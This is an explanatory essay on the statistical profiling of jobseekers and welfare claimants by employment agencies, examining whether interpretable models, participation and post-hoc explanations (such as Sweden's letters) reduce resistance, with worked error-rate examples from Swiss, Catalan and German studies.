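# Participation in the statistical profiling of jobseekers and welfare claimants, and whether it lowers resistance

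## What is statistical profiling, and what forms does resistance to it take?

Statistical profiling uses a model, fitted to the records of past clients, to predict what will happen to a new one. Employment agencies mostly use it to predict long-term unemployment, which usually means twelve months or more without work. Welfare agencies use the same kind of model to pick out claims that may contain errors or fraud. In both settings, the model gives each person a score, and the agency treats people differently according to that score.

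Caseworkers, claimants, campaigners and courts have all objected to statistical profiling tools. One proposal for reducing these objections is to use interpretable models, whose whole prediction rule a person can inspect and follow, instead of black boxes, which are too complex for anyone to understand from their structure. Räz (2025), in *Transparent and Fair Profiling in Employment Services*, compared both kinds on Swiss unemployment records and suggested that agencies may find it easier to involve jobseekers when the model is interpretable, and that such models could eventually raise trust in employment services. The proposal has three steps, any of which can fail even if the others hold: an interpretable model makes participation possible, people then participate, and their resistance falls.

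### Why employment services sort people

A public employment service is the state agency that registers jobseekers, counsels them and points them to vacancies and training. Many also pay or check benefits, though the division of labour varies a good deal. Only 38% of 75 surveyed countries provide the full range, with both income support and labour market programmes, according to *Public Employment Services urged to boost response to labour market shocks* (2026), a release from WAPES, the world association of these agencies.

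Some people who register with an employment service will have a job within weeks whatever it does, while others will still be registered a year later. *Statistical profiling in public employment services* (Desiere, Langenbucher and Struyven, 2019), a comparison published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, calls time and money spent on the first group "deadweight". Sorting people early is supposed to reduce it. Services are also under strong pressure to sort because they have too few staff to help everyone at once, and the sorting method determines who waits. *Trends in PES* (Jalvingh, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 European services, of which 20 had lost staff since 2023 and 23 named larger caseloads as a problem. In Greece the average counsellor had 665 clients in May 2024, according to the OECD's *Digital solutions for vulnerable jobseekers*.

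### Rules, caseworkers and models

There are three ways to do it, and most agencies mix them.

Fixed rules assign people to groups by a few characteristics, such as age, education or time out of work. Until October 2018, the employment service of Flanders aimed to see jobseekers under 25 within four months and everyone else within twelve. This rule was easy to understand but had little to do with risk, since a 55-year-old in Flanders is less likely to find work than a young person with the same schooling. Desiere and colleagues attribute the rule to political priorities, including the European Union's promise of early help for the young. Rules can also be complicated. Poland's used a points system based on an online questionnaire, and both caseworkers and jobseekers may find the results of such a system hard to follow.

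In caseworker profiling, the employee who meets the client relies on judgement to classify them. In Germany, as of 2019, a caseworker interviewed each new jobseeker for about an hour and then classed the person as easy or hard to place.

A statistical model uses past cases to estimate how people's characteristics relate to their outcomes, then applies that pattern to new cases. It can weigh many characteristics at once and costs less than an hour of interviewing. IZA World of Labor's *Statistical profiling of unemployed jobseekers*, a research summary for policymakers, rates models above both simple rules and a lottery, but calls the gain over a lottery modest. A prototype in Flanders got 66% of cases right, compared with 58% for a rule-based alternative, but was also more prone to discriminate against jobseekers of foreign origin, as the OECD chapter on Greece notes.

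Few studies compare profiling models with caseworkers, but Desiere and colleagues describe two. In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, a model predicted the length of unemployment correctly in about 60% of cases. Caseworkers were less accurate, tending to underestimate the length and to place too many people in the middle of the range. The Swedish service found that its model identified more of the people who became long-term unemployed than its caseworkers did, but it also wrongly flagged many more people, so the total number of mistakes was about the same. Both studies have limitations. The Fribourg records stopped at 150 days, so the researchers had to estimate anything longer, and the Swedish caseworkers may already have seen the model's output when they made their own predictions.

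It is hard to establish which countries use which profiling method today. In the newest survey, answered from April to June 2025, Jalvingh and colleagues asked whether profiling was done digitally or in person. Estonia reported an entirely digital process, and Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden a mostly digital one. Eighteen services mix digital and in-person steps. Six work mostly in person, and Czechia, Finland, Hungary and Romania entirely so, although Finland expects to introduce an AI-based assessment of support needs in 2027. These answers are a poor guide to the method used. Croatia works mostly in person, but its counsellors use statistically assisted profiling. Greece reports a mix, and its tool uses fixed rules to divide people into five groups based on about 30 questions.

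The last full country-by-country list of statistical profiling dates from 2019, but later publications update parts of it. The OECD's *Harnessing the potential of digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of advice to Bulgaria's employment agency, names several current users. Junquera and Kern, in *From rules to forests*, studied the rules in force in Catalonia, and Räz confirms that Switzerland still uses no statistical tool.

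| Main method | Where |
|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Greece, Catalonia |
| Caseworker judgement | Switzerland; in 2019 also Germany, Luxembourg and Slovenia |
| Statistical model | Estonia, Flanders, Wallonia, Ireland, the Netherlands, Portugal; in 2019 also Australia, Austria, Denmark, Italy, Latvia, New Zealand, Sweden and the United States |

In an OECD questionnaire from spring 2023, 78% of employment services had some type of profiling tool, and roughly one in six had one that used AI, mostly large collections of decision trees. The much higher figures for "AI in employment services" (19 of the 32 European services in 2025) also include chatbots, document recognition and vacancy matching.

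### What hangs on a score

Profiling usually first affects whether and when a jobseeker meets a counsellor. In the Netherlands, only people with a high predicted risk get an early face-to-face interview. The rest use online services, and a counsellor invites them if they are still out of work after six months. The Flemish service sorts people by their predicted chance of finding a job within six months: red for below 35%, orange up to 50%, yellow up to 65%, and green above that. It helps the red group first, along with a "black" group whose data are missing, and the others as capacity allows. In Greece, the most employable receive an automatically generated action plan, while others meet a counsellor.

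Scores also affect spending. They can steer people towards or away from training and other paid programmes, which was the purpose of the three service streams in Austria's tool. Ireland and the Netherlands have used profiling to plan budgets, and Australia and Sweden have used it to set what they pay the private firms that look after jobseekers.

A fraud model works the same way until the last step, where a high score leads to an investigation. The person has to produce documents, and may also have to receive an inspector or wait for a payment. If a model wrongly marks someone as likely to stay unemployed, they may lose an afternoon to a counselling session, or get a training place they did not strictly need. Someone wrongly flagged for fraud gains nothing from the investigation. This difference probably affects how willing people are to accept each kind of tool, so attitudes towards one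 are weak evidence about the other.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A risk score is the model's estimate of how likely the outcome is for one person, commonly a number between 0 and 1. Some agencies instead predict the chance of finding work, so a low score means high risk. The agency picks a threshold and flags everyone whose risk is above it. A false positive is a person the model flags who would not have become long-term unemployed, and a false negative is a person who becomes long-term unemployed without being flagged. Recall is the share of people who become long-term unemployed whom the model flagged, and accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct.

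Swiss figures show how these fit together. In the records that Räz used to build the models, about 20% of jobseekers became long-term unemployed. Räz then set the threshold so as to catch 80% of them, and accuracy came out at 63%. For 1,000 jobseekers that means, in round numbers:

| | Became long-term unemployed | Did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 330 | 490 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 470 | 510 |
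| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 160 is 80% of 200. Accuracy of 63% means 630 correct predictions, and since 160 of those are correct flags, the other 470 must be people whom the model rightly left alone. That leaves 330 false positives. So the agency flags nearly half of its clients, and two in three of the people it flags would have found work without any special attention. (Strictly, they would have had at least one month without benefits in the first twelve, which is how the Swiss data define the outcome. Some will have left the register with no job.)

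A lottery that flagged 490 people would include about 98 of the 200, so the model finds 62 more. Whether that makes the model worth using depends on what people gain from being flagged and any harm it does to the 330 flagged wrongly. Accuracy doesn't measure either. An agency that flagged nobody would help no one, yet it would be right about 80% of people, compared with the model's 63%. In the German records behind *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), where about 15% of spells last more than a year, flagging nobody would be 85% accurate. Accuracy claims, such as the 95% that the OECD reports for Estonia's tool, should therefore be treated with caution unless they come with the share of people with each outcome.

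Researchers tend to compare models using the AUC ("area under the curve"), which doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person from the 200 a higher score than a randomly chosen person from the 800. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Recent models of long-term unemployment score roughly between 0.7 and 0.8, so they put between a fifth and a third of such pairs in the wrong order. The AUC is useful for ranking models, but it doesn't show how many people an agency will wrongly flag, because that depends on the threshold, which is a policy choice.

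The threshold for getting help is often a budget choice. *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) analyses a set-up in which the agency ranks people by predicted risk and helps them from the top down until it runs out of places, so capacity fixes the threshold. In a simplified version of the paper's model, when places are very scarce, a small increase in places does far more good than a small improvement in prediction. A jobseeker who is angry at getting no help may therefore be objecting to the number of places, which redesigning the agency's prediction model would not change.

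### Participation in design, in use and in adoption

"Participation" covers very different activities here, and it helps to ask first what people are taking part in.

Participation in design means that affected people help choose what the tool predicts, which data it uses, which variables it includes or where the threshold lies. Participation in use means that the jobseeker or the caseworker can see an individual assessment, discuss it, correct the facts behind it or overrule it. Participation in adoption means having a say in whether the agency should have the tool at all.

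Participants can also have more or less say. The standard reference is Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an article about American urban renewal and anti-poverty programmes, in which officials often announced participation but conceded little power. The ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, only look like participation. Arnstein classed the next three, informing, consultation and placation, as tokenism, because people may hear and speak but have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. The top three, partnership, delegated power and citizen control, transfer some real power. Four levels are enough for profiling: the agency informs people, consults them, shares the decision with them, or gives them a veto. The first two match Arnstein's informing and consultation, sharing the decision corresponds to partnership, and a veto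 is one form of delegated power.

Official advice on profiling mostly recommends the lower levels of participation for jobseekers. Desiere and colleagues want frontline staff involved in developing, testing and introducing a tool. They also want jobseekers "involved more", but by this they mean telling jobseekers their results and how the agency will tailor its services. The OECD chapter on Bulgaria goes further and recommends consultation, in which the agency still makes the decision. It advises engaging counsellors and jobseekers throughout development, collecting their feedback and trying out any questionnaire on both groups before launch.

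Jobseekers can have more say in how a tool is used in their own case. A Dutch counsellor and client may adjust the client's profile in conversation. In Norway the computer only suggests a category, and a counsellor has to approve it. The Dutch questionnaire was voluntary in 2019, and Australians could skip some sensitive questions, with the warning that gaps might make the assessment less accurate. A voluntary questionnaire comes close to a personal veto, because jobseekers can decline to be scored. But they have no influence over what the model predicts or whether the agency uses it on everyone else. Arnstein's ladder was about collective power, and a person can be quite high on it in the use of a tool but at the bottom in its design and adoption. Letting caseworkers override the tool doesn't directly give jobseekers any say either. To assess a claim that a system was "participatory", readers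 need to know who took part, in which of these activities, and what would have happened if they had said no.

### Four kinds of resistance

Broadly defined, resistance is any refusal to accept a profiling tool, from quietly ignoring its scores to suing over them. Four groups can resist, and they have different means of doing so.

People being assessed can withhold information, contest a result, file an appeal or stay away from the agency. Researchers can count some of this, but the counts are hard to interpret. About 70% of Dutch jobseekers answered the voluntary questionnaire. The other 30% may have distrusted the tool, found its twenty statements tedious or never opened the message, so counting them all as resisters could overstate resistance. Appeal counts can understate it, because people can only appeal against a score they know about. An agency that doesn't disclose its scores will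 therefore receive few appeals, even if its clients are dissatisfied.

Caseworkers can resist more subtly, by overriding the score, disregarding it, or entering data that will produce the answer they want. They can also stop caring. Räz mentions a Polish tool that left caseworkers disengaged from a decision that had in effect become automatic. In the statistics, such disengagement looks like perfect compliance. Researchers study caseworkers through override rates, interviews and field trials, but sometimes the evidence is missing. The Swedish tool of the early 2010s was a separate web application, voluntary for staff, that kept no record of its use, so the Swedish service could not establish whether caseworkers had consulted it.

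Organised groups resist profiling through campaigns, complaints to regulators, and lawsuits, as they did with the Dutch and Austrian tools. The evidence on this form of resistance consists of a few individual cases. Courts decide whether an agency had a legal basis, gave adequate reasons, or discriminated, so a system can be lawful even if everyone resents it. One organisation with a good lawyer can also end a system that most of its subjects have never heard of.

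The wider public can disapprove of profiling, which pollsters measure with surveys. In an OECD survey of 27 countries, only 40% of respondents thought that government use of AI to help process benefit applications was good for users (OECD, 2025). The other 60% were not necessarily opposed, since such surveys include many people with no firm view, and most respondents have never experienced what they are judging. Survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary the description of a tool, can show which features shift opinion, but they still measure opinion about a description.

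Because the measures differ so much, a finding about one group is weak evidence about the others. Caseworkers may grow friendlier to a model once they have the right to overrule it, while claimants notice no change. People surveyed may prefer a transparent tool that caseworkers find useless because it repeats what they could see for themselves. The same change can even reduce resistance in one group and strengthen it in another. If an agency publishes a readable model in which being a woman or being over 50 visibly lowers the score, some jobseekers may appreciate the candour, but an organisation preparing a discrimination complaint can use the model as its main evidence.

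## How would an interpretable model make profiling more participatory?

Räz links interpretable models to lower resistance in only one sentence, writing that they offer a path to a more participatory use of profiling, which "may encourage use of profiling tools and lower resistance." The passage is about caseworkers, so the resistance is mainly theirs. Räz also suggests involving jobseekers, but more tentatively.

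Räz did not test this conjecture. No jobseeker or caseworker saw a score, and Räz leaves the question of how to present individual explanations to them for future work. The source Räz cites for the idea does not test it either. *Time to Question if We Should* (Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, 2021) draws on an online workshop to argue that everyone affected should help design such systems. It reports that counsellors find it hard to judge a score without knowing its basis, which supports the first half of Räz's sentence. But while Räz hopes for less resistance, Delobelle and colleagues wanted agencies to discuss ways for people to contest and refuse these systems. They also questioned whether anyone should build profiling tools for employment services at all.

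So the citation does little for the proposal, and the argument has to rest on what a readable model lets people do.

### How the model adds up a score

Räz's preferred interpretable model is the explainable boosting machine. No employment service was using one when Räz wrote, though Amsterdam had tried one on welfare applications. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe the version Räz used, which comes from a free software package. It calculates a jobseeker's risk as a sum:

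log-odds of long-term unemployment = baseline + one term per variable + terms for some pairs of variables

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A risk of 20% means odds of 0.25 and log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, of −1.39. The model uses log-odds so that it can add or subtract any amount and still give a probability between 0 and 1.

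Each variable's term comes from a curve, which can rise, flatten out and fall again. The age curve, for instance, has a value for every age, and the software looks up the value for the person's age. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, also adds up terms, but it normally gives each numerical variable a single weight, so every extra year of age shifts the log-odds by the same amount.

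The software learns the curves by starting with rough predictions and fitting a very small decision tree to the remaining errors, using only the first variable. It adds a small fraction of the result to that variable's curve, then does the same for each of the other variables. It repeats this round many times, often thousands, and the steps are so small that the order of the variables hardly matters. It also looks for pairs of variables that predict better in combination and gives each pair its own term.

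Suppose a jobseeker is 56, has weak German according to the agency's records, and has paid unemployment contributions for a certain number of months. The numbers are invented, and all other terms are zero for this jobseeker.

| Term | Contribution | Running total | Risk so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −1.39 | −1.39 | 20% |
| Age | +0.6 | −0.79 | 31% |
| Language | +0.4 | −0.39 | 40% |
| Contribution record | −0.2 | −0.59 | 36% |

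The last step turns the total into a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.59), or about 36%. Without the language term, the total would be −0.99 and the risk about 27%.

Language therefore accounts for nine percentage points in this case, but the same +0.4 would raise a risk of 3% to only about 4.4%. The contributions are constant in log-odds but vary in percentage points, which is awkward to explain in a face-to-face meeting.

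### What there is to dispute and discuss

Suppose the agency flags everyone whose risk is above 30%. The language entry then determines whether this jobseeker is flagged. If they passed a German exam in the spring and nobody updated the file, they can point this out, and the caseworker can correct the entry and recalculate the score with them.

Mistakes of this kind are probably common. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. It needs more than 130 entries per person, so if typists get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of the questionnaires will contain at least one error. At the same rate, 44% of files would contain an error with the 57 variables in Räz's full model, and 14% with a model that uses 15.

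Even with a black-box model, an agency could show jobseekers the data it holds on them, fix the errors and run the model again. A readable model also shows which errors matter, so a caseworker with twenty minutes can check the three entries that account for most of the score.

An interpretable model also helps people allow for facts it leaves out. Rudin points out that COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and that judges are supposed to allow for this themselves but many may not know they should. A transparent model would let them see the omission. The Swiss variables Räz lists include nothing about caring for children or relatives. A caseworker who can see this can take a client's sick parent into account without counting the same fact twice.

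An objection to the age term is harder to deal with. The jobseeker is 56 and the model has applied the age curve correctly, so there is no error to correct. The jobseeker is objecting to the tool's design, which the caseworker cannot change. Räz notes that policymakers could publish an interpretable model so that researchers and the public could scrutinize it. That would give outsiders better arguments, but the agency's procedures determine whether anyone has to consider them.

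The curves also leave out much of the design, including why the agency chose to predict twelve months of unemployment, where it set the threshold and what happens to people above it. Bach and colleagues (2023), who built profiling models from German records, describe training an accurate model as just one of a series of design decisions. A readable model therefore helps most with participation in use, and less with participation in design or adoption.

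Even once the model is in use, people can benefit from errors in their data. Where a flag brings an early interview or a training place, the jobseeker in the example would lose that help by correcting the language entry, because their risk would fall from 36% to 27%. Someone who understands the score and wants the help has a reason not to correct the mistake.

Other kinds of participation don't depend on an interpretable model. Räz cites a German study in which researchers asked jobseekers how soon they expected to find work and added the answers to the data. The predictions improved, and the model was a random forest, which is a black box.

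### What a readable model costs in accuracy

If interpretable models predicted much less accurately, using them would mean more wrong assessments of jobseekers. Räz tested whether they do on the records of Swiss benefit recipients from 2014 to 2019, with between 164,000 and 181,000 cases a year. Räz trained each model on one year's records, tested it on the next year's, and set the 2019 data aside until all the other work was finished.

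Two of the five models, logistic regression and the explainable boosting machine, were interpretable. The other three, random forest, gradient boosting and XGBoost, each combine hundreds of decision trees. A random forest averages trees built separately, while gradient boosting builds each tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones. XGBoost is a faster variant of gradient boosting. The table gives each model's AUC, which is the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case that the model ranks in the right order.

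| Model | Average AUC, 2015–2018 | AUC, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.772 | 0.762 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.769 | 0.750 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.765 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | 0.753 | 0.744 |
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.759 |

XGBoost ranked about 75 more pairs in 10,000 correctly than the explainable boosting machine in the first four years, and about 26 more in 2019. It would be hard to justify a black box to a jobseeker with such a small difference. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Räz considers this not quite right, because a small gap remained, but the practical conclusion is much the same. Räz also warns that the absolute figures are preliminary, because some variables may have been added to the files late enough to contain hints of the outcome.

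The result for logistic regression is a bigger problem for the proposal. In 2019 logistic regression came within 0.0004 of the explainable boosting machine, for reasons Räz could not identify. It is also the most common profiling model in OECD countries, used by six of them in the 2019 comparison. If a formula that people can inspect were enough to make profiling participatory, those six countries should already have participatory profiling. Poland's points system had an even simpler formula, which added up the scores for 24 questions. But the agency did not disclose the scoring (Berman, 2024, *Too Far Away from the Job Market*), so the people it scored had no more insight into it than they would have had into a neural network.

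Evidence from Catalonia suggests that the gap can be larger. On unemployment spells from 2022, Junquera and Kern got an AUC of 0.742 with logistic regression and 0.763 with gradient boosting, much like the Swiss results. In a narrower sample that left out people who had joined a labour market programme or who spoke neither Catalan nor Spanish, logistic regression dropped to 0.646, while a random forest reached 0.735. They did not try an explainable boosting machine, so this is stronger evidence against plain logistic regression than against Räz's preferred model.

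Junquera and Kern also measured calibration, which is important if people are going to discuss their scores. A model is well calibrated if, among people with a predicted risk of 36%, about 36% do become long-term unemployed. The AUC doesn't measure this, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Junquera and Kern imagine a jobseeker who considers moving to another region after hearing that their risk is 95%, but who might have stayed if the figure had been 55%. In the full 2022 sample, the probabilities from logistic regression were off by 17 percentage points on average, compared with 11 for gradient boosting, and logistic regression predicted about twice as many long-term unemployed people as there were. Räz compared the Swiss models by AUC, so it is still unclear whether their percentages are accurate enough to tell a client.

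The full Swiss model, with its 57 curves and 30 pair terms, may also be hard to read. Rudin cites the rule of thumb that people can keep between five and nine things in mind at once. Additive models are usually easy to interpret when their curves are few and smooth, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field. The full Swiss model's curves were neither few nor smooth.

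Räz found that dropping up to a third of the variables made little difference to the AUC. With only five variables, the AUC was just below 0.74, compared with 0.768 for the full model in the same year. A model that fits on one sheet of paper is therefore possible, but if you paired people who had the predicted outcome with people who didn't, it would rank about 300 more pairs in every 10,000 in the wrong order.

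Five of the original curves also had spikes and sudden jumps, which a domain expert judged to be artefacts. At a spike, two jobseekers with almost the same previous income can get noticeably different scores, which no caseworker could defend. When Räz replaced the jagged curves with smooth ones in the 30-variable model, the AUC fell modestly, and fell further in one of the four years.

A subtler problem is that pair terms could let two versions of the model give a jobseeker the same score for apparently different reasons. *Interpretable Survival Analysis for Heart Failure Risk Prediction* (2023), a medical study that used the same type of model, explains that part of a variable's contribution can move between its own curve and its pair terms without changing any prediction. To prevent this, the software has to apply a convention for where that part goes.

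Finally, Räz adjusted the model for fairness between age groups. With one threshold for everyone, false positives became more common with age, as did long-term unemployment. Räz then used separate thresholds for people aged 15–29, 30–44 and 45–65 to equalise the false positive rates. Overall accuracy rose, but recall fell from 80% to 66%. In every 1,000 people, 200 become long-term unemployed, and the model would now identify 132 of them instead of 160.

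The adjustment leaves the curves unchanged and would work equally well on a black box. But it complicates the conversation at the desk, because a 44-year-old and a 45-year-old with identical scores may now be treated differently, and neither could discover this from the curves. Affected people could reasonably help decide whether equal error rates are worth missing 28 more people in every 1,000. They could do this without understanding the model, as long as somebody showed them the two sets of figures.

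### Explaining a black box afterwards

An agency can also keep its black-box model and add post-hoc explanations, which are approximate accounts of why the model gave a certain output. Rudin's main objection is that such explanations must be wrong some of the time. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, the agency could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it can't tell which group they are in.

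An explanation can also closely match a model's predictions while giving the wrong reasons for them. Rudin describes a reoffending model that uses age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in American data, so a second model built to explain the first could reproduce many of its predictions with the rule that someone is high-risk because they are black. A defendant who disputed that rule would be contesting something the original model never did. This is the more damaging problem for participation, because a person who disputes the wrong reason wastes their one chance to object.

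Flanders has a black box of this kind, a large collection of decision trees. Räz mentions a Flemish study of post-hoc explanations for it, which compared two techniques for splitting a prediction into contributions from each variable. One uses Shapley values, a game-theory rule for dividing a joint result among those who produced it. The other is a much faster approximation. The results were very similar, so an agency with many clients could use the faster technique to produce explanations on the spot.

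Rudin's 90% argument doesn't quite fit this case, because Shapley contributions add up exactly to the model's output. They are still less useful than the terms of an additive model. In the invented example, anyone could subtract the language term and get the new risk. In a forest, the effect of language may depend on the person's age, occupation and region all at once, so the listed contribution doesn't show what would happen if the entry changed, and somebody has to run the model again to find out. The Flemish researchers checked the techniques against each other and against technical measures, but these checks don't show whether jobseekers could do anything with the results.

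### What Swedish jobseekers learn from their letters

A Swedish case shows what can happen to post-hoc explanations when they are communicated to the public. In 2020 the Swedish employment service introduced a tool that largely determines who gets into Prepare and Match, a programme in which private providers offer guidance and training. Berman compared the letters that jobseekers receive with how the tool works.

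A neural network estimates the person's chance of having a job within six months. The agency combines this estimate with how long the person has been unemployed, and uses thresholds to sort people into three groups: too close to the job market for the programme, suitable for it, or too far away. The agency occasionally moves the thresholds, partly to keep enrolment within its budget.

Successful jobseekers get a letter automatically, while the others have to request a written statement. In the letter, the agency explains that it has used statistics to assess "how near you are to the job market" and names the four factors that contributed most, such as unemployment duration and city of residence. It doesn't give their values or say whether each counted for or against the person. It also leaves out the thresholds, so someone may be "too far away" this month because there are fewer places than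 last month, and have no way of knowing why.

The list of factors is also unreliable. Unemployment duration always comes first because the template puts it there. The agency ranks the other factors with LIME, a technique that approximates the network around one case with a simpler model and uses that model's weights as the explanation. LIME can give different explanations for the same prediction. Here it also explains only the estimated job chance, which is one part of the decision. In Berman's example, the agency considers a 50-year-old too near to the job market after two weeks without work. If age had lowered the estimated job chance, the letter could still list it as a reason for the person being "near", the opposite of its real effect.

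Berman contrasts this with sample wording from the Swedish Social Insurance Agency for a reduction in sickness benefit. The recipient had worked 24 hours a week, which is more than half-time, for more than three months, and therefore could not get more than a quarter of the full compensation. A jobseeker given only the word "age" has nothing to dispute, but a person who gets this letter can dispute the hours or the conclusion that their capacity for work has improved.

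An interpretable model would solve part of the problem. Berman suggests letters with points, for example five points towards a greater need for support because of long unemployment, and three points away from it because the local labour market is good. These would be accurate by construction. The Swedish service's own experiments suggest that it wouldn't have to give up accuracy either. A simple linear model was right in 66% of cases and the neural network in 68%, while a small decision tree combined with six linear models reached 74%. (All three had to work with the same limited number of places. Without that limit, giving everyone a place would have scored higher than any of them.)

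But Berman's other remedies would work with the existing neural network. The agency could describe its procedure honestly, simplify the rule that combines a jobseeker's chance of finding a job with time unemployed, and let jobseekers ask questions such as "What if I move to Stockholm?" Many of the faults Berman found come from the wording of the letters, so replacing the network but keeping the template would leave jobseekers about as uninformed as before. Berman's evidence is an analysis of texts, so it doesn't establish how jobseekers read the letters.

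### From reading a score to acting on it

Räz expects that jobseekers who get a faithful explanation can contest the prediction and adapt their behaviour. Computer scientists call the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision "recourse", and according to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), it depends on both understanding the decision and acting to change it. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup argue in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) that an explanation used to contest a decision has to describe the model accurately, whereas advice on what to change has to be accurate about the world. An explainable boosting machine is very good for the first purpose. For the second, it offers only correlations, because its curves show which characteristics went together with long unemployment in the past.

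In the smoothed Swiss curve, risk rises with previous insured income up to about 4,000 francs, falls between 4,000 and 6,000, and rises again above that. Räz imagines a caseworker advising clients above 6,000 to lower their income expectations, while being more careful with those in the middle, and notes that this assumes a close relation between past income and expectations. But lowering their expectations wouldn't change their score, because the variable is income they have already earned. The curve also doesn't show why high earners stay unemployed. If they are holding out for a similar salary, the advice might still shorten their search. If there are few vacancies in their specialism, it might only lower their pay.

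The contribution record is harder still to interpret. Räz thinks its curve very likely reflects the rules on eligibility for benefits. Since the Swiss definition of long-term unemployment requires twelve months of benefits, someone whose entitlement runs out after nine can't meet it, even if they look for work for another two years. A jobseeker who sees −0.2 next to "contribution record" may take it for good news, even though it partly means their benefits will run out sooner.

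Jobseekers also can't change many of the inputs to a profiling model. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, criticise explanations that give the smallest change in a person's data that would reverse a decision, because people learn from them where they need to get to but not how to get there. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) points out that such a method, taken literally, can recommend that someone "lower their age". Much of the Swiss list is also fixed, including gender, the industry of the last employer, previous income, sickness days and the calendar month. Education and languages take months or years to improve. The inputs jobseekers can change quickly are mostly what they tell the agency about their plans, such as how far they would travel, how many hours they want to work, and which jobs and regions they are considering.

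Because these answers are easy to change, jobseekers who understand the model can change its prediction without changing the outcome it stands for. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup illustrate this distinction with a hospital that screens visitors for Covid by their symptoms. A visitor who takes cough drops may get past the model but is just as infectious as before. Denmark has used a profiling tree with only five variables, which Berman praises for being simple enough to show to jobseekers in full. In that tree, anyone who is not confident of finding work gets a predicted risk of 83%, whatever their other answers. A jobseeker who has read it can claim to be confident to get a lower score, or keep the 83% if they think it will bring more help, but neither answer itself makes them more likely to find work. The Flemish model relies heavily on clients' online behaviour as a sign of motivation,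 and publishing that fact would presumably lead clients to click more, whether or not they were more motivated.

If many people respond in this way, the advice can stop working. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when applicants follow a model's recommendations and the organisation then refits the model on data that include them. In its example, a company screening software engineers finds that good candidates tend to have either a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Rejected applicants could pursue either. A degree teaches them something, so it will still predict ability, but activity on GitHub is easy to fake with automatic tools. Once enough applicants fake it, it stops predicting ability, the refitted model gives it little weight, and those who followed the advice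 get rejected again. König, Fokkema and colleagues conclude that organisations should recommend changes only to things that cause the outcome.

Agencies mostly don't know the causes of unemployment in enough detail to guarantee that a recommendation will work. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that such a guarantee requires knowing the true equations that connect causes and effects. Partial knowledge allows at most a good probability of success. Profiling models don't provide even that, because, as IZA World of Labor notes, they predict outcomes without showing which programme works for whom. In the invented example, the caseworker can't promise that a German course would lower the risk from 36% to 27%. The course might lower it further by opening up new occupations, or not at all if the weeks in the classroom replace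 weeks of applying for jobs.

Jobseekers may well read such a promise into the explanation. In a user study, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), participants who saw charts of how much each variable mattered were good at understanding what the charts showed, but worse at judging what they left unspecified. The standard explanation from an explainable boosting machine is a chart of this type, with a bar for each of the 15 largest contributions. A caseworker who shows a jobseeker this chart would need to explain that the language bar is a reason to check the language entry, and that evidence that a language course would help has to come from elsewhere, ideally from a trial of the course.

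## Why involve jobseekers and caseworkers, and is less resistance a good reason?

Jobseekers and caseworkers can discuss a readable model, but an agency still needs a reason to hold that discussion and act on it. One reason is that clients and staff know things that the records omit. Another is that people who bear the consequences of a tool are entitled to a say in it. A third is that people may accept a tool more readily once someone has listened to them. Advocates often treat these as a single reason, but they call for different kinds of participation, and only the third is about resistance.

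### What jobseekers know that the records leave out

An agency's records show when somebody last worked and what they earned, but not that a former colleague has promised to call next week or that the person has decided to hold out for a better job. In *Predicting Re-Employment*, the German study that Räz cites, Van den Berg, Kunaschk and colleagues (2023) tested how much this private knowledge adds to a prediction.

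The researchers studied 1,158 newly unemployed people in five German regions, all over 25 and receiving unemployment benefits. Four to six weeks after they became unemployed, a survey company phoned them and asked how likely they were, from 0 to 100%, to get a job in the next six months. Their caseworkers had separately recorded whether they expected the person to find work within six months, usually after a first meeting of about 50 minutes. The third prediction came from a random forest trained on the records of people who had become unemployed in the same regions a year earlier.

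Just over 53% of the 1,158 found a job in time. Nearly half had been 100% certain that they would.

| Prediction by | Expected to find a job | Correct predictions | Of those who found no job, share wrongly expected to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobseekers | almost 80% | 63.0% | about 68% |
| Random forest | about 67% | 64.7% | about 52% |
| Caseworkers | about 53% | 59.7% | 43% |

(The 43% is the published figure. The other two entries in the last column follow from the columns before it.)

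None of the three did very well, given that predicting that everyone would find a job would have been right 53% of the time. The differences in accuracy between them were not statistically significant. But they made different mistakes, so combining them helped. In a regression, the forest's prediction alone accounted for 8.4% of the variation in who found a job. Adding the jobseekers' predictions raised this to 13.0%, while adding the caseworkers' instead raised it to 10.2%. All three together accounted for 14.0%.

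The gain in correct predictions is smaller. The best combined rule predicted that a person would find work only if both the forest and the jobseeker predicted it. It was right in 66.2% of cases, about 17 more people out of 1,158 than the forest alone. The researchers derived this rule from the same people they tested it on, so it might do worse on others. They could not include the answers in the forest because it needed around 15,000 cases to reach its full performance.

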